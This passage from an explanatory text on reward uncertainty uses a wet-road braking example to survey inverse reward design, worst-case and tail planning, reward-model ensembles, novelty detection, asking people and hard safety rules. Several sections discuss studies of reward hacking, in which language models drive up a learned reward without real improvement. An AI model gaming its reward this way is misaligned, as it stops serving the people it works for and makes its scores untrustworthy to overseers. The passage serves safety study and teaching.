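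Labellers could also give reasons for their choices, as they already do by ticking options in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. At the crossing, two people might both prefer late braking in the wet, one because they don't expect a skid and the other because they think the time saved is worth the risk. A form that listed those two reasons would distinguish them, but one that offered only "faster" and "safer" would record the same tick from both.

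## Acting cautiously when the reward is uncertain

Labels from several roads can narrow down the skid penalty, but some doubt usually remains, especially about roads that nobody labelled. A car that simply maximizes its learned reward does not account for this doubt. Engineers can instead have it evaluate its options under several possible rewards and avoid behaviour that would be disastrous under any of them. They can also set limits on the car's behaviour that apply regardless of the reward. These safeguards make the car slower or less widely available, and each protects against only some kinds of error.

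### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards fast routes and penalises grass. When the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

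Their solution is to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the setting she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

$\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice writes, and $w^*$ is the list that expresses what she really wants. $\xi$ is a path the robot takes in the training setting when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as steps on grass. A higher $\beta$ describes a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. Since the training map has no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, so Alice's reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

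The same reasoning applies at the crossing. Suppose an engineer thinking only of dry roads chooses between writing a skid penalty of 5, which makes the car brake late, and one of 500, which makes it brake early. With $\beta = 1$, an engineer whose real penalty is 5 writes 5 about 73% of the time, and one whose real penalty is 50 writes 5 about 68% of the time. If the two real penalties were equally likely beforehand, seeing a 5 changes the odds only to 52:48 in favour of 5. The written penalty is therefore almost no evidence about how the car should brake on wet roads, which depends on whether the real penalty is 5 or 50.

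Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The robot sampled rewards that Alice might have meant and chose the path with the best worst-case result across the sample. It avoided lava more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked well when Alice's reward used the measurements directly, but it did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. It then had to infer a reward over the raw measurements from routes planned on the classified map, and the classifier's categories are not a linear function of those measurements.

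The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good, such as a giant pot of gold. This drawback grows with the number of harmless unfamiliar things the robot meets.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm infers a common reward from them. An engineer could write one reward for dry roads and another for wet ones. However, an engineer who thinks both roads have the same grip would probably write the same reward twice.

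### Planning for the average, the worst case or the tail

Suppose the engineers think the skid penalty is probably 5 but could be 50. Early braking is worth 0 in every case.

| Skid penalty | Probability | Late braking, dry | Late braking, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.975 | +0.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | +0.75 | −4 |
| Average | | +0.95 | +0.05 |
| Worst case | | +0.75 | −4 |

On the dry road, both penalties favour late braking, so a car that plans for the worst case brakes late, as does one that plans for the average, and its caution loses nothing. On the wet road, the worst-case car brakes early, while the average-case car still brakes late. Braking early loses 0.5 per approach if the penalty is really 5, but braking late loses 4 per approach if it is really 50. The average-case car's choice is also fragile, because it would switch to early braking if the probability of the higher penalty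 were 12% instead of 10%.

In worst-case planning, one very unlikely reward can determine the whole plan. Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages over a chosen share of the worst possibilities. If that share is the worst 20%, half of it has a value of −4 and half has +0.5, so late braking on the wet road scores −1.75. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), engineers choose how to weight this figure against the ordinary average. In this example, the car would brake late only if the average had more than 97% of the weight. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, which a car needs for steering and braking.

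Cautious planning can also depend on an arbitrary choice of which plan is worth 0. In the table, early braking is always worth 0. If the engineers set late braking to 0 instead, early braking on the wet road is worth −0.5 or +4. Its worst case is then below 0, so the worst-case car brakes late, even though the road and the penalties have not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this problem and suggest measuring every plan against a fixed reference. If the reference is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. That is sensible in Lavaland, but a car that stops in moving traffic may cause a collision.

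### Ensembles and pessimistic training

A neural reward model normally gives one score, with no indication of how reliable it is. Engineers can get a range of scores by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their starting values or in the labels they learn from. McKinney and colleagues explain that labels hardly constrain a network's scores for behaviour unlike anything in the clips, so the network may give some of that behaviour a very high score by accident. When they trained new policies on a single network, some did much better than the original policy, but almost as many received almost no reward. Averaging several networks tends to lower these accidental high scores.

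*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an ensemble's average reward is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, the improvement from training on that average carries over to the true reward.

Engineers can also use the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtract a penalty when its members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules and the plain average are limits or approximations of one formula. If $r$ is the uncertain reward, the cautious score is

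$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

In this formula, $\beta$ controls the degree of caution. A very large $\beta$ gives the average reward, and a very small one gives the worst-case reward. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. The table shows both versions applied to late braking on the wet road, with the same two penalties and probabilities as before.

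| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1 | −1.79 | −0.86 |
| 0.1 | −3.77 | −9.06 |

At the bottom of the table, the bell-curve version gives a score far below −4, the worst value that either penalty allows. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because they contain too little information to estimate much beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. The paper is theoretical, and the formula helps only if the spread of scores reflects how wrong they might be.

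*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compares several rules for combining evaluators' scores on school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, five evaluators scored them, and each rule selected the answer with the highest combined score. Averaging all five scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one evaluator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of five alternative rules, including using the lowest score and penalising disagreement, picked correct answers significantly more often than the plain average. But the test had little power to distinguish between the rules, because only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

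Another approach is to build caution into the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly look for answers that it might overrate. In each round, a language model writes several answers and the reward model scores them. Training then lowers the top answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still fitting the reward model to the human labels. Choosing summaries with the adjusted reward model raised their win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

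Caution in one stage of training might cause problems in the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, each with a different strength of penalty for departing from its original behaviour, then trained each version further on a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises without a matching improvement in true performance, was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. But three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the penalty makes answers less varied, but they measured almost no difference in variety before the second stage. The result is a reason to test the whole training process, but only weak evidence that caution generally makes reward hacking worse.

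### When every candidate shares the mistake

All these methods need at least one candidate reward to be roughly right about the danger. In the previous section's example, the labellers thought a wet road was as safe as a dry one, so the learner inferred a skid penalty below 10. The remaining candidates might then be penalties of 5 and 9, under which late braking in the wet is worth +0.5 and +0.1. Both values are positive, so the car brakes late whether it optimises the worst case, the average or the tail. It loses 4 per approach because the true penalty is 50, which the learner has ruled out.

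An ensemble trained on those labels would have the same problem, and its members might agree closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal such an error. If five reward models all give late braking +0.5, the true value could be +0.5, or it could be −4, which would make all five scores 4.5 too high. Disagreement between the models can reveal questions the labels leave unresolved, but the labellers may still have been wrong about the road when the models agree.

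Adding more models has a limited effect when their errors overlap. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five models with unrelated errors reduces the variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four evaluators reduced the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. The true number of independent evaluators may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

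*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports the same problem in trained language models. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onward, but for many kinds of reward hacking, all the members still gave high rewards to the hacked outputs.

Xu and colleagues' method would not remove a shared mistake either. If it lowered the score for late braking on the wet road, the reward model would predict the mistaken labels less accurately, which training penalises. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly model designers' errors as independent and leave systematic errors to future work.

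Engineers can protect against a shared mistake by including it among the possibilities they consider. If they allow that labellers might believe the wet skid rate is 0.5%, a preference for late braking is compatible with any penalty up to 200. A car that plans for the worst case then brakes early on the wet road, which gives up 0.5 reward per wet approach if the penalty really is 5. The engineers also have to think of the mistake in advance.

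### Matching new situations to familiar ones

A car that treats everything new as dangerous will be very slow, and most new things are harmless. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) proposes reusing a learned reward by matching unfamiliar objects to familiar ones with the same purpose. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush. A language model compares the demonstration with routine movements, such as the shortest path, and infers an intent, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot later sees modelling clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush because both are art supplies, but it marks a toothbrush as irrelevant. The robot then scores its plans with the original reward, as if the clay were a paintbrush, without retraining.

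In simulation, Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often each method identified which of two trajectories the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by about 7% on moving a mug and sweeping up a spill. Methods that compared names or appearances confused a toothbrush with a paintbrush, and a paper ring with a diamond one. GIFT also did better in tests of two tasks on a real robot arm.

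GIFT can fail if the language model describes the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and it cannot decline a match when the match is uncertain. The experiments also used clean descriptions of each object, which a camera system might get wrong. They varied the objects and their layout but not the dynamics.

A change in dynamics could make a sensible match dangerous. A wet crossing and a dry one serve the same purpose for a driver who wants to get across promptly. If GIFT matched them and the learned reward gave late braking +0.75, the car would brake late in the wet and lose 4. The match would be less harmful if the reward were defined on outcomes, provided the planner used the road's actual grip.

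Amin and colleagues prove that matching changes a plan's score only slightly if the matched situations are similar enough and the reward varies smoothly with similarity. But this bound covers only how much matching changes the learned reward, not how far that reward is from what the person wants, so a reward that already gives +0.75 on both roads satisfies it perfectly.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and asking for help

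The car could instead check whether a situation resembles its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for language models. It trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct when a language model produced 512 candidates for each problem.

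| Method of choosing | School maths | Unfamiliar reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Most familiar answer | 80.3% | 22.1% |

The small network learned only from school maths. On the unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so a modest penalty may be too weak when the reward model can't score the tasks reliably.

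Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity from the predicted reward may not help a car on a flooded road, where braking early and braking late could be equally unfamiliar. The penalty would then lower both scores by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged. A detector of unfamiliar driving conditions should therefore trigger a specific fallback, such as slowing down.

Suppose 10% of approaches are wet and a detector recognises 95% of them, but raises a false alarm on 5% of dry approaches. The car brakes early whenever the alarm sounds and late otherwise. The average loss per approach is 0.034 from false alarms and 0.02 from missed wet roads, for a total of 0.054. Without the detector, a car that always brakes late loses 0.4. However, the detector works only for conditions missing from the training data. If the dataset contains wet clips with mistaken labels, wet roads are familiar and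 no alarm sounds.

When the reward is uncertain, the car could also ask a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be important for correcting faulty rewards. In the example with penalties of 5 and 50, the best choice on the wet road without asking is worth 0.05 on average. If a person reveals the true penalty first, the car can brake late when it is 5 and early when it is 50, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile for a single approach if the delay or staff time reduces the reward by less than 0.40, and this limit is higher if the car can reuse the answer.

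At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres in a second, so it has to ask long before the crossing or slow down while it waits for an answer. The wording of the question also matters. Someone who thinks wet roads are safe would answer yes to "May I brake late here?", but could still judge soundly how bad a skid is compared with a delay. Asking helps with uncertainty that the car has recognised. A car whose only candidates are 5 and 9 has no reason to ask, because both favour late braking.

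### Limits outside the learned reward

Engineers can also set rules that no reward can override. For example, they could forbid late braking whenever the estimated chance of a skid exceeds 1%. This rule allows late braking on the dry road but forbids it on the wet one, even if every labeller approved of it and every reward model scored it highly. It can therefore prevent harm when labellers and reward models share a mistake about grip, which ensembles and worst-case planning miss.

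The rule can forbid late braking even when it is worthwhile. On a damp road with a 1.5% skid rate and a penalty of 50, for example, late braking is worth +0.25. The rule also depends on a good estimate of grip. If the car uses the dry skid rate of 0.5% in the rain, it will brake late anyway. Engineers could avoid relying on that estimate by having the car assume wet grip on every road, but it would then lose 0.75 on each dry approach.

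Rules cover only the hazards that engineers have thought of, and they can conflict. For example, a car that must brake early may have a lorry close behind. Engineers must then decide which rule takes priority, using the same kind of judgement about harm that labellers make.

The broadest limit is to keep the car out of conditions it hasn't been tested in. Driving standards use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A company might allow its car to drive only on dry roads. This prevents harm in the rain from any error in the reward, including errors nobody has identified. But the company gives up every wet journey, including those on which the car would have braked early and driven well.

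The car still has to recognise when it is leaving its domain, for example when rain starts mid-journey. It then needs a tested way to slow down, hand over to a person or stop somewhere safe. The limit also offers no protection inside the domain. If the company adds wet roads to the domain because its reward model matches the judgements of labellers who overestimate grip, the limit no longer keeps the car off them.
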